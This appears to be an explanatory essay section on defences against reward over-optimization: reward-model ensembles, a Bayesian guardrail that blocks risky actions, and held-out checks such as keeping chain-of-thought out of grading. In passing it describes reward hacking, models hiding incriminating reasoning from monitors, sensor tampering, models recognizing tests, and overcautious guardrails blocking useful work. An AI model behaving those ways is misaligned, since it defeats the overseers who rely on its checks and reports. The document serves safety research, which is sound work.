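Developers who optimize against a reward model can train several reward models and use the lowest score for each answer. The imagined opponent chooses which model scores each answer, and always picks the one that gives the lowest score. If at least one model does not overrate an answer, the lowest score doesn't overrate it either.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They based their experiment on that of Gao and colleagues. A gold model with 7 billion parameters stood in for people, and the five smaller proxies differed only in their random seeds. In one version they also reversed a quarter of the gold model's judgments, because human raters disagree at about that rate.

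With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline when answers were chosen by the lowest of the five scores, but it did decline when they were chosen by the average and the labels contained errors. For proxies with 44 million parameters, ensembles reached a final gold score about 30 percent higher than a single proxy did when the labels were correct, and about 75 percent higher when the labels contained errors.

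The results for reinforcement learning were weaker. Using the lowest score from several reward models reduced over-optimization, but to eliminate it, Coste and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for departing from the original policy. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the policy's final quality.

All of this depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges overrates 10 percent of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, only one bad answer in 100,000 gets past all five. If instead 2 percent of bad answers have a feature that misleads every judge, about 2 percent get past, and a sixth judge with the same weakness would not catch them. Optimization then makes those answers more common, as it did with the rare faulty answers in best-of-n sampling.

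In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found such shared mistakes in reward models trained on real preference data. They made 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models on general text and fine-tuning each one five times. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data, but when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

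This variety helped in a test where the judges selected summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared these with ordinary summaries and preferred the selected one 85.3 percent of the time with a single judge, 87.3 percent with five judges from the same pretraining run, and 90 percent with five from different runs.

But the reward models also shared some biases. In the preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8 percent of answers were lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half were. Summaries optimized for quality doubled in length, while those optimized for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization moves the answers far from the training data, where the reward models can all be wrong in the same way, so that their agreement is mistaken for certainty.

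The two experiments therefore support different conclusions. The second is the better guide to practice, because human raters' slight liking for longer summaries can teach several judges the same wrong preference, while randomly reversed labels don't. Eisenstein and colleagues also found more over-optimization when they evaluated the results with a language model not trained on the preference data than when they used the reward model trained on it.

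They also found that taking the lowest score generally worked less well than the alternatives, and that a plain average was usually the best method or close to it. A possible reason is that the lowest score is noisier. If five judges' scores scatter equally around the truth on every answer, with normally distributed errors, the lowest score is on average 1.16 standard deviations too low for every answer. This constant offset doesn't change the rankings, but the lowest score also has about 1.5 times as much random error as the average. Taking the lowest score helps only where the judges disagree more about bad answers than about good ones.

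Training a reward model on comparisons fixes only the difference between its scores for two answers to the same question. One model may therefore score every answer to a question ten points lower than the others do, and so always give the lowest score. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected this by training each model to keep the sum of its two scores for a pair close to zero.

Researchers have since looked for reward models that need less computation or differ more from one another. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested one network with three separate final layers, which performed about as well as three full reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews research that found such ensembles less effective than ones in which each reward model has its own small set of adjustments throughout the network. It also describes newer reward models that route each question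 to specialized parts of a network, though these usually take more computing resources to run. Reward models that share most of a network probably share many errors too, so a developer who chooses this design should check for shared biases, such as favoring lists, before relying on it.

### Cautious guardrails

A reward ensemble contains a few reward models, and none of them is guaranteed to be right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that uses many theories of the world and assumes that one of them is true. The guardrail starts with a prior over the theories and updates it as observations arrive. Before the agent takes an action, the guardrail finds the plausible theory under which harm is most probable, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a limit.

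To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories. Let p be the prior probability of the true theory and δ the risk of failure that the developers accept. If α is less than δp, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

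true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory

for all actions at all times.

The proof shows that the true theory is unlikely ever to drop off the list. Consider the number 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. Under Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies this number by

probability of the observation under all theories, weighted by belief / its probability under the true theory

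This factor is at most 1 when averaged over what the true theory produces, because the true probabilities cancel and the remaining ones add up to no more than 1. The number therefore doesn't rise on average. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has at most a δ chance of ever exceeding 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δp, which is more than α, and the theory stays on the list.

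The proof assumes that the prior gives the true theory a nonzero probability p, but it does not require observations to be independent or to come from a stable source. The smaller p is, the smaller α must be. If p is 1 percent and δ is 5 percent, α must be below 0.0005. If p is one in a million, with the same δ, α must be below 0.00000005, and many more mistaken theories can then block an action.

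Each additional theory can cause more false alarms. Suppose every plausible theory wrongly predicts harm for 5 percent of harmless actions, and these errors are independent. With 20 theories, the guardrail blocks 64 percent of harmless actions, and with 100 it blocks more than 99 percent. It would then prevent nearly all of the agent's useful work, and users would have a strong reason to switch it off.

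Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation. An agent chose among ten slot machine arms for up to 25 rounds, and an unusually high payout made the machine explode. The agent could observe ten yes-or-no features of each arm but not which of them raised the payout, so it began with 1,024 equally probable theories. With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a simple guardrail that averages the probability of harm over all theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

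The theorem guarantees nothing in that simulation unless α is below 1/1,024. For larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the danger more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for actions that were fairly safe. When an action had a true 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance. So a high rate of cautious estimates is poor evidence of safety unless developers check the dangerous actions separately.

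The limit on the risk of a single action also needs to account for how risk accumulates over many actions. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, has a 93 percent chance of causing at least one.

One advantage of the guardrail's caution over averaging is that it can block an agent from tampering with a sensor before this first happens. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when a sensor records harm. They make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so no amount of data gathered during that time can separate them. Under the second theory, an agent that disables the sensor does no harm. If α is small enough, both theories stay on the list, and the guardrail can block the tampering, provided that the first theory counts it as harm.

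Bengio and colleagues list overcaution among the unsolved problems, and suggest that the agent could learn from a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. They also expect a real guardrail to need a neural network to estimate the probabilities. An agent might then learn to exploit errors in those estimates, as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

### Held-out checks

Developers can make such learning harder by keeping the guardrail's results out of the training score. When the check is held out this way, the opponent can still produce any model that scores well, but he learns nothing from the check about which models would pass it.

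The best-known use concerns the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Developers monitor it for signs that a model intends to cheat. If the reward depended on this text, a model could learn to leave out the incriminating parts and cheat anyway. OpenAI's stated practice, as of September 2026, is that automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. (A grader here is a language model that scores another model's work.)

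The rule is easy to break by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how graders saw the chain of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not made the chain of thought less useful for monitoring, and the review mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Even a grader that sees only final answers can influence the reasoning indirectly, because the same parameters produce both.

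A check also loses value when developers consult it repeatedly, but a worst-case calculation can put a bound on the loss. Suppose the check uses secret, randomly drawn test cases, and any bad model chosen without knowledge of them has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. The developers test ten models in turn and adapt their training after each verdict. If they learn only whether each model passed, each verdict can lead to at most two different next models, so there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 models they could end up testing. The chance that at least one bad model among these would pass is therefore at most about 0.1 percent, however the developers adapt.

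If each verdict is instead a mark out of 100, the number of possible models exceeds 10¹⁸ and the calculation guarantees nothing. Developers who want to reuse a check should therefore reveal as little of its result as they can. The calculation covers only models that pass by luck, so it offers no protection against a model that recognizes it is being tested, or against bad behaviour that the test cases never provoke.

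Ignoring distant results is another way to limit what training can respond to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training in which outcomes beyond a short time horizon never change the model, while an overseer's approval guides it towards steps that look useful in the long run. Without this limit, a programming agent that writes tests before code could learn to write easy tests because they raise its final reward. According to the same source, Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2025 that short-horizon training with approval can prevent cheating spread over several steps. However, an overseer who approves of easy tests would still teach the agent to write them.

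### Which design suits which environment

The designs protect against different powers, so the choice among them depends on where errors come from:

| Design | What the opponent may choose | Environment it suits | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious guardrail | Any plausible theory | Fixed | A true theory missing from the prior |
| Quantilizer | The hidden cost of each action | Selected by a score | Repeated use, a bad trusted distribution |
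| Reward ensemble | The harshest judge for each answer | Selected by a score, with varied judges | Errors that all the judges share |
| Held-out check | Any model that scores well | Selected by a score | A model that recognizes the check |

In a fixed environment, scoring well doesn't make errors more common, and errors don't change in response to the safeguard. Observations then gradually rule out mistaken theories, so a cautious guardrail can become less restrictive. If no mistake would be catastrophic, averaging over the theories is usually good enough and takes fewer resources than planning for the worst case.

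When a system chooses actions by their score, developers can combine a check with a quantilizer. If one trusted action in 1,000 is bad and the check misses 1 percent of bad actions, then one trusted action in 100,000 is bad and passes the check. A quantilizer with a q of 0.01 can raise this share to at most one in 1,000, even if the score includes the check's verdict. With an unrestricted maximizer, the same check could fail every time, because the action with the highest score may be a bad one that passes the check.

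An adaptive opponent can make any of these numbers out of date. A bank might measure the hidden cost of its clerks' decisions before handing the work to an AI system, but fraudsters who study the new system will send it requests that the clerks never saw. A model that conceals its aims is a harder case. If its developers think concealment is plausible and include it among the theories a cautious guardrail considers, the guardrail will allow only actions that would be safe even if the model were hostile. The model could still do routine work that someone else can verify, but not work that its developers would have to take on trust.
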